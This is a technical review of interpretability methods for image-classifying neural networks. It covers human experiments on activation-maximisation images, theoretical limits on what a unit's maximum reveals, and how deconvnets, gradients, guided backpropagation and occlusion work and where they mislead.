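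A control experiment shows that even the easy scores need careful interpretation. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could solve the task by elimination, using the weakly activating images to see what the unit does not respond to. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Without elimination, people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

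These baselines can change which network ranks higher. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its baseline. The control used photographs, so it does not give a baseline for optimised images. Elimination is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of photographs, since they also did better in Borowski and colleagues' condition with a single strongly activating image.

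### Covering part of the image

The picking task does not test the main claim made for optimised images, that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what often appears alongside the cause. Someone who wrongly thinks that a head-detecting unit responds to lamp posts could still pick the right photograph if it is a street scene containing both.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that depends on this distinction. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of each with a square. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least. People had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. For a unit that detects heads, someone who thought that lamp posts mattered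 would tend to choose wrongly.

The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Each crowd worker saw one of five kinds of reference:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | about 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

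Every kind of reference helped a little, and optimised images had no significant advantage over the others. Simple rules did nearly as well without references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer area. The two researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores.

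This is evidence against the claim that optimised images give people a better causal understanding of a unit. But photographs also no longer had the advantage they had in the picking task. Blurred photographs showed directly which patch mattered most in each reference image, yet people did no better with them. Perhaps no reference image could help much with this task. A square of fixed size can hide several features at once, and people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

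Fel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 174 people to test MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave in the image. They used output units, which represent whole classes, from two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. People did significantly better with MACO's images than with those made by the older Fourier method. The Fourier method's images made no significant difference compared with no images. The experiment had no condition with photographs, so it does not show whether MACO closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

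### Newer images and newer tasks

The most recent methods produce images that people find easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which optimises images to match the activations of real photographs, in a study with 58 participants. Participants rated how well an image matched the name of its class, and how well an image for a hidden unit matched the photograph patches that excited the unit most. They also described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tests. Describing the images was the most demanding test because participants had no label to guide them. Görgün and colleagues used a text model to measure how close each description was to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods.

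However, an image that resembles VITAL's reference photographs will score well on all three tasks. The ratings and descriptions show that the images are plausible, but not that a person who sees one can predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph.

Colin and colleagues asked people to make predictions about new photographs without giving them alternatives to choose between, so they could not answer by elimination. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature responded in those photographs. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, while others described the feature in words. The features were directions in the activations of six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose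 model, to 86 for a transformer of the same size trained on labelled images.

So people can learn a good deal about where a feature responds when they see the optimised image, photographs and heatmaps together. Because every participant saw all three, the experiment cannot separate the contribution of the optimised image from that of the other two. The results also give a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own understanding. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, with an average of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking, and different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less than for any other model.

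### Do optimised images take the same path through the network?

People might struggle with optimised images because the images are hard to interpret. A more basic problem would be that the network processes them differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in an unmodified GoogLeNet. If an optimised image for the class "cat" shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs across the network's layers.

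They used output units because it is clear which class each one stands for. For each layer, they recorded the activations for two inputs and calculated a rank correlation, which is high when the units that respond most to one input also respond most to the other. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs made up of a photograph and an optimised image for its class. Calling the average correlations $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{opt}}$, the score for a layer is

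$$\frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the optimised cat is as similar to a photograph of a cat as another cat photograph is. A score of 0 means that it is only as similar as a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane. For example, if a cat photograph had a correlation of 0.50 with another cat photograph, 0.30 with an aeroplane photograph and 0.32 with the optimised cat, the score would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

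The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third, where maximising the output unit forces some agreement. The low scores extended to middle layers, which earlier work had described as responding to more complex patterns. Differences in only the earliest layers might not have mattered, since an optimised image of a cat could have unusual colours or edges and still show the right parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

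That conclusion is strong for a test of one visualisation method on the output units of one network. The two kinds of image could activate the same few units that matter most for "cat" but differ in hundreds of others, and a correlation across the whole layer would barely reflect the overlap. The test does show that an image can strongly activate an output unit without producing the intermediate activations that natural images produce. Geirhos and colleagues treat the test as a necessary check, so passing it would not prove that a method is reliable. This is especially relevant to VITAL, which is designed to match activations in several layers and might score well for that reason alone.

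They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also studied mathematically whether a better search could solve these problems. They supposed that the search works perfectly, finding the image $x_{\max}$ that excites a unit most, the image $x_{\min}$ that excites it least, and their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They then asked how well anyone could use these to predict the unit's activation $f(x)$ for another image $x$.

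A person who knows nothing else can always guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no method of prediction is guaranteed to do better for neural networks in general. Take any unit $f$ and any rule $D$ that turns the visualisation into a prediction for every image. There is always another possible unit $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation for which

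$$\sup_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error over all images. A second theorem shows that the visualisation cannot guarantee a correct prediction even of whether an image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Even very simple units can have the same optimised images but respond differently to other inputs. Suppose two pixels can each take values from 0 to 1. One unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are bright and their minimum of 0 when both are dark, so a perfect search returns the same images for both units. When only the first pixel is bright, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

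Fixing the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, would separate these two units, because the best image for a linear unit is then a rescaled copy of its weights. Units in deeper layers are not linear, so two of them can still share a best image but detect different things. For example, both might respond most to a whole dog's face, while only one also responds to an eye on its own.

Knowing more about the unit can help. If it has a single input and its response is known to be a straight line, the two extreme points determine the response completely. If the activation is known to change no faster than a sufficiently low limit, the visualisation can at least show whether some images produce activations nearer the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues found that many weaker assumptions, such as that the response never falls as the inputs rise, are not enough.

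The theorems concern the worst case, and trained units may be far from it. People who scored 82% with optimised images evidently learned something that the theorems do not guarantee. Natural examples have a similar limitation, since nine photographs from the top of a unit's range also reveal little about the middle. This fits the sharp drop in accuracy for both kinds of image when the test photographs were less extreme.

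### The strongest response and the clearest picture

A search usually produces several images from different random starts, and researchers have to decide which to show. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found that the image with the highest activation, the natural choice, was not always the most recognisable. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts brain activity, as measured by a scanner, from what a person sees or hears. Bladon and Bent searched for images that would maximise its predictions for seven brain regions, with five random starts for each.

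All the images optimised for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, contained facial features, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activation. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend looking through several results and choosing a representative one by eye. However, a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one. Showing all the results would avoid this problem.

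A higher activation also does not reliably indicate a more natural image. The optimised image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. This comparison uses only one photograph, but it illustrates how far the search can move beyond ordinary inputs. When the search could also adjust colour, the activation was almost the same, at 0.343, but fine coloured texture made the face less clean.

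### Optimised images as hypotheses

The experiments above mostly test whether optimised images help people understand what a unit does better than photographs do. Defenders of the method can answer that the images are instead useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* is an example of this use in brain research.

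In that 2025 study, researchers synthesised images to maximise the predicted responses of individual voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Images for voxels in known face regions showed clear eyes and mouths, and those for scene regions showed things like buildings and streets. Images for some voxels outside the established regions showed shapes like upright bodies, which is preliminary evidence of a body-selective patch that the researchers had not been looking for.

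Optimised images can also reveal that a supposed concept is mixed with its background. Researchers often find a direction for "car" in a network's activations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish photographs with cars from those without, based on their activations. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this for 148 concepts in ResNet50, and the probes were right 81% of the time on average. They then trained new probes without examples of the concept, using photographs that the first probes had wrongly accepted. The new probes still reached 74% accuracy, so much of the original accuracy could have come from things that merely tend to appear alongside the concept.

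The optimised image for the ordinary "car" direction contained stretches of road and vegetation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained directions to match the outlines of objects, and the images for these had less road around cars, less water around boats and less grass or hay around horses. This gives some support to the claim that optimised images show what causes an activation rather than what merely co-occurs with the cause, because the search added road only if road, or something resembling it, raised the activation.

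The researchers compared these images by eye, but the images did not show everything the directions responded to. For "building", a map of where each direction responded showed that many relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly as a sign of open sky. This was hard to see in either the optimised images or the photographs that activated the directions most strongly.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network rather than confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other evidence such as natural examples. In the 2021 covering experiment, the combination was no better than either kind of image alone when people relied on their own judgement. But a researcher with access to the network can measure what those participants had to guess. If the photographs that excite a unit contain heads and lamp posts, and the optimised image contains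 only a head, the researcher can cover the heads and then the lamp posts in the photographs and record the unit's activation each time.

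## How does deconvolution work?

Deconvolution traces a unit's response to an existing photograph, whereas activation maximisation builds a new image for the unit. Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution as a way of examining a trained classifier in 2013 and called their reversed network a "deconvnet". Researchers also use "deconvolution" for two other things, so the name can be confusing.

### What the name means

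In mathematics and signal processing, deconvolution means undoing a convolution, which slides a filter along an input. Astronomers used it to sharpen early Hubble Space Telescope pictures blurred by a flawed mirror. For example, sliding the filter (2, −1) along a row of five pixels, (1, 1, 2, 1, 2), gives 2×1 − 1×1 = 1 at the first position and (1, 0, 3, 0) over all four positions. Someone who knows the filter, these four results and the last pixel can recover the other pixels exactly. The fourth result requires $2x - 2 = 0$, so the fourth pixel is 1. The third requires $2x - 1 = 3$, so the third pixel is 2, and the first two pixels can be found in the same way.

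A deconvnet uses the transposed filter instead of solving for the original input in this way. The transposed filter spreads each result back over the pixels it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights. From (1, 0, 3, 0), it produces (2, −1, 6, −3, 0), which has the right length but is not the original row. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) argues against the name "deconvolution" for this reason and prefers "transposed convolution".

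The other meaning comes from networks that produce images, such as the generators used in activation maximisation. These networks need layers that turn a small grid into a larger one, which many programmers call "deconvolution layers". *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?* (Shi, Caballero and colleagues, 2016) traces such layers to *Deconvolutional Networks* (Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which was about learning image features without labels. The layers became common after the 2013 visualisation work. An upsampling layer learns its own weights and usually keeps no record of pooling positions, whereas the deconvnet reuses a trained network's filters without further learning and depends on the recorded positions.

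### From one activation to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus's procedure has six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network. In each pooling region, record the position of the largest value. These records are the "switches".
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the region with zeros.
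4. Rectify: set any negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed filters of that layer. For a two-dimensional filter, this means flipping it vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out the unpooling where a layer has no pooling, until the signal reaches the pixels.

In the example above, the filter turned (1, 1, 2, 1, 2) into (1, 0, 3, 0). A ReLU changes nothing here, since no value is negative. Max pooling in pairs then keeps (1, 3), with switches at positions 1 and 3. To find what produced the 3, we set the 1 to zero, which leaves (0, 3). Unpooling gives (0, 0, 3, 0), and rectifying leaves it unchanged. The transposed filter spreads the 3 over the third and fourth pixels with weights 2 and −1, so the projection is (0, 0, 6, −3, 0).

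The switches matter because pooling discards position. The row (0, 1, 1, 2, 1) also gives (1, 3) after pooling, but its switches are at positions 2 and 4. Projecting the same 3 through these switches gives (0, 0, 0, 6, −3), one pixel further right. Without the switches, the reverse pass would produce the same projection for both rows.

The third and fourth pixels were 2 and 1 in the photograph but are 6 and −3 in the projection, which are the filter's weights multiplied by the activation. The negative value means that brightening the fourth pixel would have lowered the activation. In a deep network, the switches arrange the filters of many layers to match one photograph. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) point out in *Striving for Simplicity* that the projection is therefore conditional on the photograph and does not directly show what the unit has learned.

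### Gradients and saliency maps

Most of the deconvnet's calculation is the same as the backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the gradient calculation, like the deconvnet, uses the flipped filters at a convolutional layer and sends the signal to the position of the largest value at a pooling layer. In the example, the gradient of the 3 with respect to the five pixels is (0, 0, 2, −1, 0), and the deconvnet's projection is three times this.

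Simonyan and colleagues started the backward pass from a class score instead of a feature map. Their reasoning begins with a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

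Each pixel has three weights, one for each colour. The pixel's value in the saliency map is the largest of their absolute values, so weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give a value of 0.5. Because the map ignores the sign, it does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps find objects by entering them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which required a box around each object. Because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, they used its strongest parts as the starting point for a program that separates regions by colour. Their top-5 error, which allows five guesses per image, was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from class labels, not object locations, so this is fair evidence that the gradient tends to highlight the right object, although the gradient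 does not identify a concept within it.

### Three rules for a ReLU

The deconvnet and the gradient differ in how they handle the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero on the forward pass. On the way back, each position has two values, the input $X$ that the ReLU received when the network processed the photograph and the signal $R$ returning from the layer above. For example, three positions might have forward inputs (2, −1, 3) and returning signals (−1, 4, 5).

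| Rule | Lets the signal through where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $X > 0$ | (−1, 0, 5) |
| Deconvnet | $R > 0$ | (0, 4, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | $X > 0$ and $R > 0$ | (0, 0, 5) |

The gradient blocks the 4 because the ReLU at that position was off, so a small change to its input would not have changed its output. The deconvnet lets the 4 through, so its picture can include structure from units that were inactive for this photograph. Of the three rules, only the gradient keeps the −1 at the first position, which means that a stronger response there would weaken the chosen activation.

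Zeiler and Fergus tried the gradient's rule and found that it produced significantly less clear pictures. This is a reason to prefer the deconvnet's pictures for their plausibility, but not evidence that they represent the network more faithfully.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation because the deconvnet did not produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no pooling layers and therefore no switches. For the first three layers, they could project a unit's pattern without using a photograph. They argue that units in higher layers respond to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent them, and the method needs a photograph to select one pattern. Guided backpropagation gets the information about the photograph from the record of which ReLUs were on, instead of from switches.

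Springenberg and colleagues compared the methods by eye. They replaced the strides in their trained network with max pooling so that they could run each method with or without switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, while the deconvnet failed completely without switches. Because adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they also tested CaffeNet, which was trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures.

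Guided backpropagation is still in use. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity to mark the parts that positively influence the network's output. The method removes negative signals at every ReLU, so the map may omit evidence against a diagnosis. There is also some doubt about how much these pictures depend on the chosen unit rather than on the photograph.

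### What Zeiler and Fergus did with it

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations in a set of validation images, projected each separately, and displayed the projections beside the original image patches. From these, they described the network's layers as progressing from corners to textures to whole objects.

Comparing the projections with the photographs shows what the projections can add. The patches that most strongly activated one map in the fifth layer had little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. With photographs alone, a researcher would have the same problem as with the lawn mower on grass. The projections also exaggerated some features, such as dogs' eyes and noses, which suggests that these contributed most to the activation.

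Zeiler and Fergus repeated the projections as training progressed. The patterns in the lower layers settled after a few passes through the training images, but those in the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Stopping training once the lower layers had settled would therefore leave the upper layers undeveloped.

The best-known result of the method is a redesign of AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues' winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet's first-layer filters responded to very fine or very broad patterns, with little in between, and some showed no pattern. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) suggests that such "dead" filters can result from a high learning rate or poorly chosen starting weights. The projections from the second layer contained false patterns (aliasing), which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's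 stride of 4, the number of pixels its filters moved at a time. For example, reading every fourth value of the stripes 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 1, 1, which loses the stripes, while reading every second value gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which preserves them.

They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new projections had no visible aliasing, and there were fewer dead filters. Classification improved too:

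| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with larger layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its five highest-scoring classes is correct. Combining six networks reduced the top-5 error on the test images to 14.8%, compared with 16.4% for five of Krizhevsky and colleagues' networks combined.

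This is good evidence that the pictures helped engineers, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right. The redesigned network also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet's were sparse because its designers had split it across two graphics processors, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the smaller filters and stride. Engineers could also have seen the first layer's faults without a deconvnet, because that layer's filters can be displayed directly as small images.

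### Covering part of the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus used their sliding grey square to check the projections. At each position, they recorded the total activation of the strongest fifth-layer map, the probability of the correct class and the most probable class. This test is now called occlusion. If $x_{\setminus R}$ is the photograph with region $R$ covered, the effect on class $c$ is

$$\Delta_R = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

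If covering a woman's head lowers the pedestrian probability from 0.88 to 0.30, the effect of that region is 0.58.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the projection of the strongest map showed the dog's face. Covering the face with the square reduced both the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not the ball, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection shows what stimulates the map, because covering the region in the projection sharply reduced the map's activation. But they published only three photographs, and in the other two, as described earlier, the strongest map and the class depended on different things.

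In their 2013 preprint, Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of images to test whether the network treats the same body part alike in different photographs. They used a very small sample, five pictures of dogs facing the camera. They covered the same part, such as the left eye, in each picture, recorded which activations in a layer rose and which fell, and measured how much this pattern differed between pictures. In the fifth layer the difference was 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts of the dog. The layer therefore responds somewhat consistently when an eye is covered, although nobody had labelled eyes. By the seventh layer the gap had almost closed (0.068 to 0.069 for the three parts, 0.073 for random ones), perhaps because the upper layers are distinguishing between breeds.

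Unlike a projection, occlusion changes the input and measures the resulting prediction. It needs only the network's output, so it works on any classifier. But it is slower than a deconvnet, which needs one pass in each direction. Moving a 48-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 529 runs of the network. The size of the square also matters. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a large mask can remove several features at once and a small one can give noisy, unstable results.

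Covering a region also adds an artificial edge to the image. In the worked example, setting the third and fourth pixels to zero changes the row to (1, 1, 0, 0, 2) and the pooled values from (1, 3) to (2, 0). The 3 disappears, as intended, but the first value doubles because brightness drops suddenly where the cover begins, and this filter responds to such drops. A class that depended only on the first value would appear to be affected by the covered pixels, even though the cover's edge caused the change. Blurring the region or filling it with realistic content reduces this problem.

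*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that removing the ventricle from two frames of a heart ultrasound video and removing it from the whole video led to opposite conclusions about whether the model used the ventricle. The researchers regard both experiments as valid tests of different questions.

Covering part of an image can also leave a prediction unchanged if another part is enough to support it. If a detector outputs "pedestrian" whenever it finds a head or feet, covering only the head doesn't change the output when the feet are visible, even though the head was enough for the prediction.

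### Why a projection does not explain the class

Like activation maximisation, a deconvnet does not use the layers between the chosen activation and the output, so its projection does not show how much that activation affects the prediction. Suppose a class score is four times the first pooled value in the example plus zero times the second. The second value, 3, is the larger and projects to (0, 0, 6, −3, 0), but it contributes nothing to the score. If the weights were swapped, the 3 would determine the whole score, and its projection would be the same.

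Zeiler and Fergus argue that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, because the network learned its features to tell classes apart. A typical feature is therefore likely to be useful for some class, but a particular unit may not have affected the classification of a particular photograph. They acknowledge that the method shows only one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer. They explain the mismatch in one of their occlusion examples by the classifier's use of several feature maps.

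Starting the reverse pass from the class score avoids the problem because the signal then travels through every layer that contributes to the score. Simonyan and colleagues did this with the gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues with guided backpropagation. However, both methods produce one picture for the whole class, which mixes the contributions of all the units and so no longer shows which concept was involved.

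### Matching projections to named objects

In *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017) tried to keep the concepts and relate them to the classification. They used ADE20k, a collection of scene photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. Each outline serves as a mask that marks the pixels belonging to an object, such as a bed or a chair.

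When they projected the same AlexNet feature map for several photographs of cats, one projection showed a cat's face or fur and another showed nothing of the cat. They concluded that a concept may be spread across several feature maps, so they looked for a group of maps whose summed projections cover the object. They score recognition using the intersection over union from Network Dissection, calculated between the pixels in the mask and those in the summed projections.

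A program adds the maps one at a time, each time picking the one that raises the score most, and stops when no map would raise it by more than 0.01. For an object covering pixels 1 to 4, a map that projects to pixels 1, 2 and 3 scores 3/4, and the program adds it first. Adding a map that projects to pixels 4 and 5 raises the score to 4/5, because covering pixel 4 helps more than wrongly including pixel 5 hurts. The program leaves out a third map that projects to pixels 1 and 2, because it wouldn't change the score.

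Xie and colleagues applied this to an AlexNet that distinguished 16 kinds of scene with 74.9% accuracy. They used 50 photographs of each kind, which together contained 370 different concepts, and the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer. The average score was 0.315. In one bedroom, the bed scored 0.802, while the chair scored 0.287 because the projections also covered lines on the wall and floor.

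They then compared the average recognition score for each kind of scene with the network's accuracy on it and found a correlation of only 0.187. Airport terminals show why it might be so low. The network recognised their floors (0.585) and ceilings (0.559) well, but these appear in any indoor scene, and it often misclassified the terminals. Armchairs and shops are better evidence of a terminal and also scored highly, but they appeared in only one of the 50 photographs.

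This led Xie and colleagues to separate concepts by how many kinds of scene they appear in. The uniqueness of a concept is

$$U = 1 - \frac{\text{number of scene classes in which it appears}}{\text{number of scene classes}}$$

Walls appear in 15 of the 16 scene classes, so their uniqueness is about 0.06. The researchers left out concepts that were rare within a scene class and divided the rest into "unique" concepts, found in at most seven classes, and "misleading" ones, found in eight or more. Accuracy correlated positively with how well unique concepts were recognised (0.454, p = 0.078) and negatively with how well misleading ones were recognised (−0.528, p = 0.036).

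These correlations cannot show that recognising concepts affects the network's decisions, although Xie and colleagues describe them as evidence that it does. There are only 16 data points, one for each kind of scene. The researchers also chose the thresholds by searching a grid for the strongest combined correlation, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. An obvious alternative explanation is that indoor scenes are hard to tell apart because they look alike, and they also happen to contain walls and floors. In that case the network would make the same mistakes even if it ignored walls.

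The recognition score can also mislead, because the program chooses its maps separately for each photograph, with the correct outline already available. With 256 maps to choose from, it can often assemble a reasonable match for a bed even if no map, or group of maps, responds to beds consistently. A high score shows that the layer contains the information needed to outline the object, but not that later layers use it. Xie and colleagues' plans for future work included covering the rarer concepts in the photographs and developing a measure of how important a recognised concept is to the decision.

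## Does a deconvolution image show the unit or only the input?

A deconvnet's projection depends on both the unit a researcher selects and the switches the network recorded while processing the photograph. The gradient and guided backpropagation also use a mask for each layer, marking which ReLUs were on. Switches and masks contain a lot of information about the photograph. If they determine most of the resulting image, a sharp dog's face could appear whichever unit the researcher selects, so it would be poor evidence that the selected unit responds to dogs' faces.

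The usual procedure makes this problem hard to notice. Researchers normally run the reverse pass on the photographs that activate a unit most. If the unit responds to dogs' faces, those photographs contain dogs' faces, so a reverse pass that only traced the outlines in the photograph would also show a dog's face and seem to confirm what the unit detects.

### Changing the unit but keeping the record

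Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested whether the image depends on the chosen unit. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the switches and masks, and started the reverse pass from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of the layer's units. They did this with the deconvnet, the plain gradient, and a hybrid that combines their ReLU rules, as guided backpropagation does. With each method, the three pictures barely differed, especially when the reverse pass started deep in the network.

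Projections from a middle layer cover only part of the photograph because each unit in such a layer is connected to only part of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same limited area when they gave the reversed network random filters, so the limited area alone doesn't show that the unit has picked out an object.

To find out what makes the pictures sharp, they built eight reversed networks by turning three components on or off: the switches, the masks, and the extra ReLU that removes negative values from the returning signal. The extra ReLU mattered most, and without it the edges of objects did not appear. The masks made the pictures much sharper, while the switches helped only slightly. A network with the masks and the extra ReLU but no switches produced an arguably crisper picture than the deconvnet.

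The switches still contain a fair amount of information. Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from AlexNet's output together with parts of the record. With the reconstruction error for the masks alone set to 100, the error was 64 with the switches alone and about 54 with both. They compare the record to the phases in a Fourier transform, which MACO adjusts, because both describe where patterns are rather than how strong they are.

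Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it does not start from a chosen photograph, and the switches and masks change as the search changes the image.

### How a random network can redraw a photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offer a mathematical reason why the selected unit matters so little. They first analyse an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a layer that computes class scores. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. They show that guided backpropagation from any class score in this network approximately returns the input image.

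Let $y$ be one patch of the image, $w_i$ the filters, and $v_i$ the weight that connects filter $i$ to the chosen class score at that patch's position.

1. The mask keeps only the filters that responded positively to the patch, so each remaining filter points at least partly in the direction of $y$.
2. The extra ReLU keeps only the filters with a positive $v_i$, so the reverse pass adds filters together and never subtracts one.
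3. If there are many filters, the parts that point in other directions cancel out, and the sum points along $y$.
4. The reverse pass returns each patch to its place, which reassembles the image.

For $N$ filters, the first three steps amount to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i\, [w_i^\top y > 0] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[\max(v,0)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,[w^\top y > 0]\big] \;\propto\; y$$

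where the square bracket $[w_i^\top y > 0]$ equals 1 if the filter responded positively and 0 otherwise. The first average is the same for every class, because the weights for every class come from the same distribution. The choice of class therefore makes almost no difference to the picture.

As a small example of the cancellation, suppose the patch is (1, 0) and there are eight filters, two copies each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one copy has a weight of +1 to the class score and the other has a weight of −1.

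| Method | Filters it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) and (1, −1), each once with +1 and once with −1 | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet without pooling | All four patterns, each with +1 | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with +1 | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch at twice its strength. If we choose another class whose weights have the opposite signs, guided backpropagation uses the other copies of the same filters and still returns (2, 0). With real random weights, the cancellation is incomplete, so the gradient and the deconvnet produce noise instead of zeros.

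Max pooling changes the result for the deconvnet. Where a filter responds negatively, the ReLU outputs 0, so max pooling usually selects a neighbouring position with a positive response. The switches then send nothing back to the negative position, which has nearly the same effect as the mask in step 1. The effects differ because a whole pooling region can be zero, or two positions in it can both be positive. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the odd texture in many deconvnet pictures.

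The argument holds only if there are enough filters for the averages to settle, and smaller filters need fewer. For filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat under guided backpropagation, while the deconvnet produced noise until they added max pooling. A network with every hidden unit connected to every pixel produced a less clear picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though it had 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image.

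### From random weights to trained ones

Trained filters do not point in all directions equally, so the proof does not cover them. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, and patches without edges tend to drop out of the image. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result "partial" image recovery. They argue that the class should still not matter because two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, had very similar distributions of weights. This is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but have their large weights on different inputs.

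The experiments on trained networks are more convincing. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, made pictures for two random classes per photograph, and measured the distance between the two pictures. In trained VGG-16, this distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient picture changed substantially, but the other two hardly did.

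Mahendran and Vedaldi had found that even the gradient picture barely depended on the selected unit. The two results may be compatible, because gradient pictures for different classes can look alike when they highlight the same region, even if their individual pixel values differ.

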